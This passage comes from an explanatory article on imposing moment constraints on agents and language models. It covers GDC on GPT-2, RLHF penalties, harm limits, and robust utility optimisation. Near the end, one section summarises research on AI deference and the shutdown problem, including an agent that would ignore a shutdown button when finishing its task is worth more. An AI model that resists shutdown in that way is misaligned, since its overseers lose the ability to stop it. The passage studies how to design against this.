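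They also found that risk can be lower for plans the agent knows little about. Suppose the preference distribution puts 92% on the goal and 1% on each of the other eight squares. Each step that certainly leads to one of the other squares has a risk of 4.6 nats. If the agent has no idea where a step leads, its prediction is uniform over the nine squares, and the risk is 1.9 nats. A familiar four-step route to the goal passes through three other squares first, so its total risk is 13.9 nats, compared with 7.6 nats for four steps whose outcomes the agent can't predict.

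This is why agents without shaping rated some failing plans above successful ones. They usually reached the goal anyway, because they chose the action with the most support across all plans instead of following the most probable plan. Trying the unfamiliar plans would also have taught the agents where those plans led. Agents with shaping and a hard preference don't have this problem, because the correct route matches the preferred squares at every step.

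Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. A hard preference is like a reward given only at the goal, and a soft one is like frequent smaller rewards. A designer who can't write a reward function is therefore unlikely to find it easier to specify a full preference distribution.

### A constraint in place of a goal distribution

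*Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer require only that the agent predict it will be in a safe region with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

Let Φ be the predicted probability of being safe before the constraint is applied. If Φ is already at least 1 − ε, the prediction stays the same. Otherwise, minimum-KL selection multiplies the probability of every safe state by (1 − ε)/Φ and of every unsafe state by ε/(1 − Φ). With Φ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the factors are about 1.24 and 0.05. This reweighting changes only the prediction, so the agent still has to find an action that makes it come true.

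Van de Laar and colleagues simulated two drones in a random vertical wind. One had to stay above a height of 1 with a probability of 99%. The other had a goal distribution, a bell curve centred on a height of 2 with 1% of its probability below 1. Over 10,000 runs that included a spell of downward wind, the constrained drone mostly kept its rate of violations below 1%, while the other regularly exceeded that rate.

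The wind accounts for at least part of the difference. Its variance is 0.2, but the goal distribution's is only 0.185, so even a drone that aims exactly at 2 will end up below 1 about 1.3% of the time. To meet the constraint in this wind, a drone has to aim at about 2.04.

The drone with the goal distribution also flew down whenever it was well above 2, even though it only had to stay above 1. The drone with the constraint made no correction at those heights. To write the bell curve, the designer had to give every height a probability, including heights they had no preference about.

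## How are moment constraints imposed on a language model?

A pretrained language model is a natural base distribution because people mostly want to keep its existing properties, such as grammatical and varied text. Khalifa and colleagues applied minimum-KL selection to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to change its output only as much as their constraints required. They called the method Generation with Distributional Control (GDC).

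A pointwise constraint applies to every text, such as a requirement that each one be about sports. A distributional constraint applies to the output as a whole, such as a requirement that half of the texts mention a woman. If all constraints are pointwise, the closest distribution to the original model comes from removing every text that breaks one and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Distributional constraints need the exponential formula, a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z(λ). When a designer combines both kinds, the method approximates the pointwise constraints with large finite values of λ.

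### Estimating the multipliers

The right multipliers depend on averages over all possible texts, which nobody can list. Khalifa and colleagues therefore draw a large batch of texts x₁, …, x_N from the base model and give each one a weight:

w_j = exp(λ·φ(x_j))

The weighted average Σ w_j φ(x_j) / Σ w_j estimates the features' mean under the reweighted distribution. Gradient descent then adjusts λ until this estimate is close to the targets. Every value of λ uses the same batch, so the model doesn't have to generate new samples during the search.

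In the main example, a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies produced biographies of women 7.4% of the time. Raising this to 50% requires giving each biography of a woman 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, times the weight of each biography of a man. The constraint's multiplier is therefore ln 12.5, or about 2.53, and the target distribution's KL divergence from the base model is 0.65 nats. The relative probabilities of biographies within each group stay the same.

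The search stops when the squared distance between the estimates and the targets falls below 0.01. This is a loose standard. With one feature it allows an error of 0.1, so a multiplier that produces 40% women instead of 50% would pass.

### Training a model to imitate the target

The formula scores a finished text, but a language model writes one word at a time, and the correct probability for each word depends on the texts that could follow it. Suppose half of the base model's biographies with one opening word are about women, but only 2% of those with another. In the target distribution, the ratio of the first word's probability to the second's is then 5.5 times what it is in the base model. Computing these probabilities exactly requires summing over every possible continuation at each word.

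One method is to let the base model write complete drafts and discard some. Keeping every biography of a woman and a random 8% of the others gives exactly the target distribution, and about one draft in seven is kept. But GPT-2 uses the word "Wikileaks" in only about 8 of every 100,000 texts. If every text had to contain it, the model would have to write an average of about 12,500 drafts for each one kept.

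GDC instead trains a second model, π, to imitate the target by an algorithm called distributional policy gradient. It draws a text x from a proposal distribution q, which at first is the base model, and updates the parameters θ of the new model:

θ ← θ + α · (P(x)/q(x)) · ∇ ln π(x)

Here α is the learning rate, and P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) is the target before division by Z(λ). Leaving out Z(λ) only changes the size of the steps. While q is still the base model, the ratio P(x)/q(x) is exp(λ·φ(x)). The update is then ordinary training on the model's own texts, except that each biography of a woman counts 12.5 times as much as one of a man.

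The new model replaces the current proposal whenever it is closer to the target. This helps most with rare features, because a word that was rare in the first samples becomes common in later ones. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with three words that appear in roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts. Training was faster with an updated proposal than with a fixed one, and the difference was larger for rarer words.

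### Results with GPT-2

In 17 experiments with pointwise constraints, every text had to contain a given word, contain a word from a list, or belong to a class such as "very positive" according to a classifier. The researchers compared GDC with three forms of reinforcement learning. When rewarded for meeting the condition, the model quickly learned to do so, but it drifted far from GPT-2 and began to repeat words. A reward equal to P(x) pushed the model towards the single most probable text. In the "very positive" experiment, all 10,000 of its samples contained the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

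The third form combined a reward with a KL penalty for diverging from the base model. It met the conditions slightly more often than GDC, but training was less stable, and in the "very positive" test two sentences made up 80% of its output. GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the most varied output overall, but some of its texts still broke the rule after 30,000 training steps.

The distributional constraints also moved the averages in the right direction without always reaching the targets:

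| Experiment | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four constraints | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only sport, half women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Only science, half women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
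| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

The features that had to become rarer came close to their targets, but those that had to become more common fell short, and science, the rarest, fell furthest short. The loose stopping rule, which would accept 40%, may explain much of the gap in the first experiment. In the second, the squared errors add up to about 0.047, nearly five times the tolerance, so most of that gap must come from sampling error or from the training step.

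A separate test suggests that the training step is hard even with exact samples from the target distribution. Khalifa and colleagues had GPT-2 write a million texts, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". They then trained a model on these texts with ordinary supervised learning. The version that best predicted held-out texts used the word only 56% of the time. Further training raised the share, but the model was by then memorising its examples. The test covered one word, with a small model and few examples, so larger models may do better.

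A designer can also impose the constraints after training, by discarding some drafts. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to do this. A trained or suitably prompted model writes each draft x, which is accepted with probability min(1, P(x)/(B·q(x))), where P(x) is the draft's unnormalized probability under the target distribution and q(x) is its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising the constant B brings the accepted texts closer to the target but rejects more drafts. The method also estimates how far the output still is from the target, which helps the designer decide when a closer match is no longer worth the extra drafts.

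### Fixing the weight or fixing the average

The KL penalty in the third comparison is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖a)

where r is the learned reward and β is a weight that the designer chooses. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the well-known solution, a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. It has the same exponential form as the GDC target, with 1/β as the multiplier.

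But here, as with a fixed price per minute for the courier, the designer sets the weight and the average follows. Suppose the reward is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and the base share is 7.4%. The optimal model then has these shares:

| β | Biographies about women |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.396 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

With a moment constraint, the designer chooses the share of texts that should be about women, and the algorithm finds the multiplier that produces it. If a newer base model wrote about women 20% of the time, keeping β at 0.396 would raise the share to 76%. A designer who had fixed the average instead would only need to solve for the multiplier again to keep the intended share.

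*Beyond RLHF* (2025) raises another objection to choosing β. The penalty should shrink as feedback grows so that the model can learn from the feedback, but with no penalty the optimal model gives one fixed response to each prompt. A moment constraint with a target short of the extreme avoids this collapse to a single response, since its multiplier stays finite no matter how much data there is. But the designer must be able to specify the target, which is easy for a share of biographies and hard for a learned reward, because the reward's scale has no natural unit.

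### Two directions of KL divergence

The two methods also minimise the KL divergence between the model and the target in opposite directions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) restates a proof that training with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖p), where p is the exponential target. Distributional policy gradient minimises KL(p‖π). The direction matters only because real models can't match the target exactly.

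KL(π‖p) is large when the model writes texts that the target excludes, but it stays moderate when the model omits many texts that the target includes. KL(p‖π) is large when there are such omissions and is less sensitive to texts that don't belong. This fits the GPT-2 results, where the model with the KL penalty repeated two sentences, while GDC kept its variety but violated some constraints.

Kruszewski and colleagues built a family of algorithms with a parameter that runs from 0, which corresponds to KL(p‖π), to 1, which corresponds to KL(π‖p). They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The target distribution kept the base model's correct proofs in their original proportions and removed the incorrect ones. On 200 test problems, the model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did much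 better than the base model when each had one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts. The model trained with a setting of 0.25 solved the most problems with 256 attempts, and the one trained with 0.999 was about as accurate as the GRPO model on the first attempt.

In theorem proving, an occasional wrong proof does little harm because the checker rejects it. Kruszewski and colleagues note that weaker adherence would be more worrying if the constraint were a rule about the model's behaviour.

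Neither kind of training necessarily reaches its optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest average reward possible at each distance from the base model, on a summarisation task and a safety task. The two reinforcement learning algorithms they tested, GRPO and PPO, stayed well below that maximum. Best-of-N, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to it throughout. A designer who calculates a multiplier before training should therefore measure the average again afterwards.

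### Holding expected harm below a limit

Most recent work on constraints for language models concerns safety. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, one learned model scores how helpful a response is and another scores how harmful it is. The language model is trained to maximise expected helpfulness minus the KL penalty, while keeping expected harm below a limit. The multiplier on harm changes during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the multiplier increases whenever expected harm exceeds the limit, so the next update gives more weight to reducing harm.

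A designer would rather keep every response below the limit, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the resulting problem is hard to solve with neural networks because it involves every possible response. The limit therefore applies to the average.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, meet the same kind of limit without retraining the language model. Their method, LARA, scores a response y to a prompt x by

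r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y)

where r is helpfulness and c is harm. Expected harm under the optimal policy can only fall or stay the same as λ rises, so a binary search finds the smallest multiplier that meets the limit. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To be cautious, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took a value near the top of the results, which needed about two minutes. The language model then writes 20 responses to each new prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

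For Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, they tried a series of limits. Lower numbers mean less harm.

| Limit on expected harm | Multiplier | Expected harm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not possible |

A limit of −3.00 has no effect, because the most helpful responses already meet it. The multiplier grows tenfold as the limit tightens from −4.25 to −4.50, which suggests that the limit is close to the strictest the model can meet. A designer who set the weight by hand would not get this warning. But the scale is arbitrary. The researchers used a limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for another model, Qwen, because the two started from different levels of harm.

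They then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using separate models to score helpfulness and harm. LARA with best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the model, and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF was better overall.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, its ratings for best-of-20 were similar whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 (the calculated value) or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. A judge that merges the two qualities would miss a gain in one that came with a loss in the other. This explanation is plausible, but the result would look the same if the constraint mainly changed features that affect the scoring models' scores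 but not other readers' judgments. Human ratings could help determine which explanation is right.

### Matching shares during training

GDC calculates a target distribution before training. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) instead, during training, compares each category's current share of answers with its target share. The model answers the same prompt 16 or 32 times, a classifier sorts the answers into categories, and answers in categories that are too rare earn more reward. In the simplest version, the extra reward is the target share minus the current share, much like the changing reward for biographies in a convex MDP.

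This simple reward is weak when a category is rare. If a category should make up a third of the answers but appears in 1 of 16, its reward is 0.27. A version based on KL(p‖π) divides the target share by the actual share and subtracts one, which gives 4.33.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model drifted towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, Spanish on the other and Python for programming. With the extra reward, it came close to an even split on all three but was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate. Some of this loss comes from the targets, one of which ruled out Python and C++, the model's strongest programming languages.

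The designer still chooses how much the shares count relative to correctness, so they are not strict constraints. The method also does not look for the model closest to the base among those with the right shares. But it is easier to add to existing training and does not require estimating the multipliers.

Another approach is to put the target in the prompt. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models on prompts that name a probability distribution. The models then sampled more accurately, even from types of distribution that were not in the training data. A designer could therefore change the target without retraining the model.

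### Rare features and unreliable classifiers

All these methods learn from samples, so they work poorly when a feature is very rare. In a batch of 10,000 texts from GPT-2, fewer than one on average would contain "Wikileaks", which is not enough to estimate a multiplier. Kulkarni and colleagues' model initially wrote nearly everything in English or Python, so they had to teach it to use all five languages before the main training. Even so, in some runs a required category fell to less than 2% of answers. Once all the answers to a prompt are in the same category, they all earn the same extra reward, so that reward cannot bring the missing category back.

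Classifier errors also matter more when the feature is rare. Suppose 7% of a model's biographies are about women, and a classifier flags all of them but also 1% of the others. Minimum-KL selection gives every flagged text the same extra weight, including the mistakes. If the constraint raises the flagged share to 50%, only 44% of the biographies are about women. If only one text in a thousand had the feature, the same error rate would mean that 91% of the flagged texts were mistakes, so the constraint would mostly add wrongly flagged texts.

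Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the size of the error in a learned reward also matters, because the solution depends on the exponential of the error divided by β. A response that the reward model overrates by one unit becomes e^(1/β) times more likely relative to the others, a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The paper also proves that averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the damage if the models' errors cancel out on average. Averaging doesn't help with a mistake that all the models share.

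### Averages over prompts

A language model may meet a limit on expected harm averaged over all prompts but far exceed it on some of them. Suppose the limit is −4. A model with an expected harm of −4.2 on 99% of prompts and +10 on the remaining 1% averages −4.06, so it meets the limit. The average also depends on which prompts users send. Chittepu and colleagues calibrate on one set of prompts, so expected harm may exceed the limit if dangerous requests are more common in use than in that set. Their cautious choice of multiplier leaves some margin for this, but they have not proved that the margin is enough.

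A model can also meet a target share overall without meeting it on each prompt. It could write about women in every biography of a nurse and about men in every biography of an engineer, and still reach 50% women overall. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by measuring shares separately for each prompt, although they also describe a version that pools many prompts. Measuring separately requires many answers to every training prompt, and one target rarely suits all prompts. For example, a 50% target would be wrong for a biography of Marie Curie, because every answer should be about a woman. Their method allows a different target for each prompt, but someone then has to choose those targets.

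## What if the constraints concern the utility function itself?

Most of the moment constraints so far have applied to the agent's behaviour. A person's answers about gambles instead constrain that person's utility function. Many utility functions usually fit the answers, but the agent still has to act for the person.

In the parcel example, delivery can now take anywhere from 10 to 30 minutes. The recipient never prefers a later delivery to an earlier one, and the scale is still u(10) = 1 and u(30) = 0.

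### From an answer to a constraint

Let s(t) be the utility the recipient loses per minute of delay at time t. s(t) is never negative, and the losses between 10 and 30 minutes add up to 1. A probability density has the same two properties, so in *Maximum Entropy Utility* Abbas calls the slope of a utility function a utility density.

The expected utility of a gamble A over delivery times is then

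E[u(A)] = ∫ s(t) P(A ≤ t) dt

where P(A ≤ t) is the probability that the parcel arrives by time t. If the recipient prefers A to another gamble B, it follows that

∫ s(t) (P(A ≤ t) − P(B ≤ t)) dt ≥ 0

The agent designed the gambles, so it knows both probabilities. Only s is unknown, and the inequality is linear in s. The answer is therefore a moment constraint, with s in place of the distribution and the difference between the two probabilities as the feature.

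In the earlier example, the recipient chooses between a guaranteed 20-minute delivery and a gamble with a 70% chance of 10 minutes and a 30% chance of 30. The feature for this choice is −0.7 before 20 minutes and +0.3 afterwards. If the recipient takes the guaranteed delivery, then u(20), which is the part of s after 20 minutes, must be at least 0.7, as before. If the recipient then turns down a guaranteed 20 minutes for a gamble with a 90% chance of 10 minutes and a 10% chance of 30, the two choices together put u(20) between 0.7 and 0.9.

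Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra (2012), in *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set*, interpret the recipient as behaving as if there were a hidden random deadline, where u(t) is the probability that the deadline is no earlier than t. The expected utility of a gamble is then the probability that the parcel arrives in time. Abbas uses the same mathematics without the deadline, to keep a person's preferences separate from their beliefs.

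### The least committed utility function

Abbas chooses the highest-entropy density s that fits the answers. With no answers, s is uniform and the utility function is a straight line, so u(20) is 0.5. Answers bend this line, and Gzyl and Mayoral (2017) point out in *Maxentropic Solutions to a Convex Interpolation Problem Motivated by Utility Theory* that constraints on the utility of particular outcomes give a density that is constant between those outcomes.

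For the recipient, u(20) rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the nearest value consistent with the answers. Each minute before 20 then lowers utility by 0.03 and each minute after it by 0.07, so u(15) is 0.85. The upper limit of 0.9 has no effect. Gzyl and Mayoral's method handles such ranges by adding a term to the dual problem that keeps a multiplier at zero unless the average would otherwise fall outside its range.

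Abbas considers cases where a patient is too ill for a long interview, a group agrees only on the order of the outcomes, or a bidder has to guess a rival's utilities. If the agent knows only the order of K outcomes, maximum entropy makes each step in utility between neighbouring outcomes equal to 1/(K − 1). Abbas shows that an equally weighted average of all utility assignments with that order gives the same result.

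But the result depends on the list of outcomes, as it did for the courier's routes. If the list is 10, 20 and 30 minutes, u(20) is 0.5. If someone adds 25 and 28 minutes, it becomes 0.75. A continuous scale has the same problem, because a utility function that is linear in minutes is not linear in speed, and one that is linear in speed gives a u(20) of 0.25. Abbas also offers a version that starts from a base utility function whose shape the analyst already believes in, but then the result depends on the choice of base. Grünwald and Dawid's worst-case argument for maximum entropy is little help here, since the recipient isn't drawing anything from s for the agent to forecast.

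### The best worst case

Preference robust optimisation keeps every compatible function. Guo and Xu (2020), in *Statistical Robustness in Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models*, write the rule as

max over x of ( min over u in U of E[u(x)] )

Here x is an action and U is the ambiguity set, the set of all utility functions that fit the answers. The agent finds each action's lowest possible expected utility and picks the action for which this is highest. Armbruster and Delage developed this approach in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. Their reason, according to Chen and colleagues, was that relying on one approximate function is risky when others close to it are just as plausible.

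Suppose the agent can send the parcel in two ways. One guarantees delivery in 15 minutes. The other has an 80% chance of taking 10 minutes and a 20% chance of taking 30.

| | Maximum-entropy value | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed 15 minutes | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 80% chance of 10 minutes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An agent that uses the maximum-entropy function chooses the guaranteed delivery, but an agent that looks at the worst case chooses the gamble. In the worst case, the recipient's utility falls by 0.3 just before minute 15 and then stays the same until minute 20. This could happen if the recipient has to leave home after 14 minutes but a neighbour can take the parcel until minute 20.

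The cautious rule accepts a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the slowest delivery. The gamble involves only the best and worst outcomes, so its expected utility is 0.8 under every function. The rule's caution applies to uncertainty about the recipient's tastes rather than to the risk of delay.

### Computing the worst case

The agent can't check infinitely many functions one at a time. The calculation is easiest if the recipient is risk-averse, meaning here that each further minute of delay lowers utility by at least as much as the one before, so the utility function is concave. The agent can replace any concave function that fits the answers with straight segments between the times that appear in the questions and the options. The new function has the same values at those times, so it fits the same answers and gives the options the same expected utilities. The agent therefore only has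 to search over the values at those times, which is a linear program. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* likewise finds that, with concave functions, comparisons of lotteries add no approximation error.

In *Utility Preference Robust Optimization with Moment-Type Information Structure*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2023) consider utility functions that need not be concave. They keep only the functions in the ambiguity set that are linear between the points of a grid. The problem can then be written as a single mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and solved with software such as Gurobi.

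A coarse grid can leave out the worst function and make an action look safer than it is. If the grid had points only at 10, 20 and 30 minutes, the lowest value of the guaranteed 15-minute delivery would appear to be 0.85 instead of 0.70, and the agent would change its choice. Adding a point at 15 minutes fixes this case. But in an investment problem, the possible outcomes change with the portfolio, so no fixed grid contains them all.

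The error shrinks as the grid gets finer. If each extra minute lowers utility by at most L, and the grid points are h minutes apart, straightening a function changes it by at most Lh/4 at any point. The straightened function may also slightly violate one of the answers, so a full error bound must include its distance from a function that fits them all. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) builds its bounds on a version of Hoffman's lemma, which limits this distance to a multiple of the violation. It covers two attributes at once, such as time and cost, and uses functions made of flat planes over triangles instead of straight segments.

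Guo and colleagues prove bounds on the error in the ambiguity set, the best guaranteed value and the best actions. They also bound how far mistakes in the person's answers can shift each of these, and they extend the model to contradictory answers, which would otherwise leave no compatible function. In their numerical tests, the computations were fairly efficient, and small errors in the answers or the outcome data had little effect.

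Liu, Chen and Xu (2021) show in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* that a worst-case plan for decisions over several stages can be time-inconsistent, meaning that the rule that recommended the plan at the start may recommend abandoning it later. This can happen if the utility function for each stage has to be the same whatever has happened before, because the utility function that is worst for the whole plan may not be the worst for the part that remains. If the worst case can differ after each history, the agent can plan backwards one stage at a time and has no reason to abandon the plan later.

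Liu and colleagues argue that tastes do depend on events, as when people valued wearing a mask differently before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their preliminary investment tests, the version with history-dependent tastes did better overall. But that version is also more pessimistic, because its worst case can involve the same person having different tastes after two histories that should make no difference to them.

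### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

Guo and Xu acknowledge that the rule can be too conservative when the ambiguity set is large. In the parcel example, the gamble could give the recipient up to 0.2 less expected utility than the guaranteed delivery, while the guaranteed delivery could give at most 0.1 less than the gamble. Under minimax regret, the agent would therefore choose the guaranteed delivery.

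The worst case also depends on how we measure it. One of Armbruster and Delage's formulations uses the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed outcome that a person likes as much as a gamble. A guaranteed 15-minute delivery has a certainty equivalent of 15 minutes under every utility function. The gamble's could be almost 30 minutes, if the recipient hardly minds any delay until the last moment and u stays just above 0.8 until then. A cautious agent would therefore choose the guaranteed delivery if it measures the worst case in minutes, but the gamble if it uses utility.

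One reply is to shrink the ambiguity set by assuming more about the person. If the recipient is risk-averse, u(15) is at least 0.85, and both rules select the guaranteed delivery. Hu and colleagues instead use a reference function and require the slope of the utility function to stay between two multiples of the reference slope everywhere. In their example, an investor called John has a reference function in which losing his whole stake lowers utility by twice as much as doubling it raises utility. For the parcel, the reference could be the straight line, which falls by 0.05 a minute. If every minute must lower utility by at least half that amount, u(15) can't be lower than 0.825, which is again high enough to make the guaranteed delivery the better choice. Both assumptions would be wrong about the recipient with the helpful neighbour.

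Hu and colleagues also prove that as an ambiguity set expands steadily, the guaranteed value falls more and more slowly, because the agent can switch to actions that depend less on the unknown tastes. Suppose the set grows from the maximum-entropy function alone to every function the two answers allow. The lowest value of the guaranteed delivery falls from 0.85 to 0.70. It reaches 0.80 a third of the way along, and from there the agent takes the gamble and the guaranteed value stops falling. A defender of the rule can add that the 0.80 holds for every compatible function, whereas the 0.85 depends on a guess.

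Chen and colleagues offer a compromise for when the questions have to stop early. They use a measure of distance between functions to find the smallest and largest utility functions in the ambiguity set, then use one between them. The resulting estimate is less pessimistic, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Choosing the next question

The agent can also ask the person more questions. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed the Maximum Utility Split method for choosing them. The method selects the outcome whose highest and lowest possible utilities are furthest apart. The agent then asks whether the person would prefer that outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The gamble's chance of the best outcome is halfway between the two utilities, so either answer halves the range of possible utilities for the selected outcome.

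Suppose the recipient is risk-averse and no minute costs more than 0.17. The two earlier answers leave these ranges:

| Delivery time | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 20 minutes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 25 minutes | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The range is widest at 25 minutes, so the agent offers the recipient a choice between a guaranteed 25-minute delivery and a gamble with a 60% chance of 10 minutes and a 40% chance of 30. If the recipient chooses the guaranteed delivery, u(25) is between 0.60 and 0.85. Otherwise, it is between 0.35 and 0.60.

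Finding the widest point is the hard part, because the width can have several peaks. Chen and colleagues show that the highest and lowest functions are piecewise linear between the points used in earlier questions, so solving a series of linear programs finds the peak in each interval. An older method, random utility split, picks the guaranteed outcome at random, and Chen and colleagues know of no proof that it eventually identifies the true function. In their tests on an artificial example, the ambiguity set shrank much faster with the new method than with random utility split, a variant of that method, or a method that cuts the set geometrically. The new method also did better in preliminary tests with a simulated robo-advisor, a program that chooses investments for a client.

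Asking about the widest range doesn't always help with the decision at hand. In this example, the assumption of risk aversion already settles the choice between the guaranteed 15 minutes and the gamble, so a question about 25 minutes can't change it. The question is useful if the agent will handle many deliveries for the same person, but not if there is only one. Questions also take up people's time, and Chen and colleagues warn that asking too many can make the answers worse. If an answer is wrong, the agent discards the half of the range that contains the true value. Later answers may reveal a contradiction, but they may also be consistent with the mistake.

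### When the set is the preference

These methods all assume that the person has one true utility function. In a multi-utility representation, a set of functions together represents the person's preference. The person finds A at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) gives axioms for this model of what it calls "indecisiveness in tastes". Someone may instead be indecisive in beliefs, with a settled utility function but no settled probabilities.

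Suppose the recipient's preference is the whole set of functions that fit their two answers. The guaranteed 15-minute delivery then beats a gamble with a 60% chance of 10 minutes, because its value is at least 0.7 under every function. But the recipient doesn't rank it against the gamble with an 80% chance. If the agent insists on an answer and uses it to halve the set, it removes part of the preference instead of learning more about it, and becomes more certain than the recipient is.

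Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study how such forced answers affect an AI assistant. In their model, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility, which only the human knows, and learns about it from the human's stated preferences. It can then act, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may let it go ahead or switch it off. If the human is fully rational, the robot always has reason to defer. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's utility instead of relying on a single best guess.

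A human who has to choose between two options they cannot compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot will interpret this as a lapse of rationality, which weakens its reason to defer to the human. They conclude that the robot's model of the human must allow for incomparable options. The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where annotators usually have to pick one of two responses. Reversals alone don't show whether an annotator was careless or unable to compare the responses, so annotators would need a way to say which it was.

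Benavoli and colleagues also consider the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and is otherwise useful. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had shown that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to influence it, and that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same result by assuming that the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so that the total utility is the sum of the two utilities. If obeying is worth 100 points, the agent will ignore the button whenever finishing the task is worth more than 100.

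Their solution has two parts. First, the value of shutting down depends on the instruction, so the human prefers the agent to be off after telling it to shut down and on after telling it not to. Second, the agent ranks its options by obedience and uses the task only to break ties, however much the task is worth. This ranking violates the continuity axiom, so no assignment of a single number to each outcome can represent it.

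Benavoli and colleagues admit that such a preference is hard to learn from data. Each answer about a lottery can show only that obedience outweighs the task by some finite factor, so the strict priority would have to come from the designer. Strict priority is also a problem when every option carries some small risk of accidental disobedience. Exact ties in risk are then rare, and the agent would give up any amount of useful work to make that risk a billionth smaller. A designer could tell it to treat small differences in risk as ties, but would then have to specify how small.

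## How does this compare with inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what people want from demonstrations of how they act, by finding a reward function that would explain them. It aims to recover the full reward function that a designer could not write down, whereas the constraint approach specifies only a few averages. The two approaches overlap, because one of IRL's classic algorithms works by matching averages, and the maximum-entropy version solves the same equations as the courier robot.

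### Matching an expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well on a motorway, so their agent watches an expert. They assume that the expert's reward for being in state s is w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of known features between 0 and 1, and w is a list of unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The expected total reward of a policy π, discounted over time, is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected total of each feature, discounted in the same way.

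Suppose the agent finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals, μ_E. Its loss of reward is then at most ε:

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The equality holds because the reward is linear in the features. The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The agent doesn't need to know w, since the bound holds for every allowed w.

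The algorithm finds such a policy by first looking for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a policy that is optimal for those weights, and repeats both steps until the margin is at most ε. The game of Miryoosefi and colleagues works in much the same way and also ends with a mixture of policies, but its target can be any convex set. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true weights, and that the bound holds even if it doesn't.

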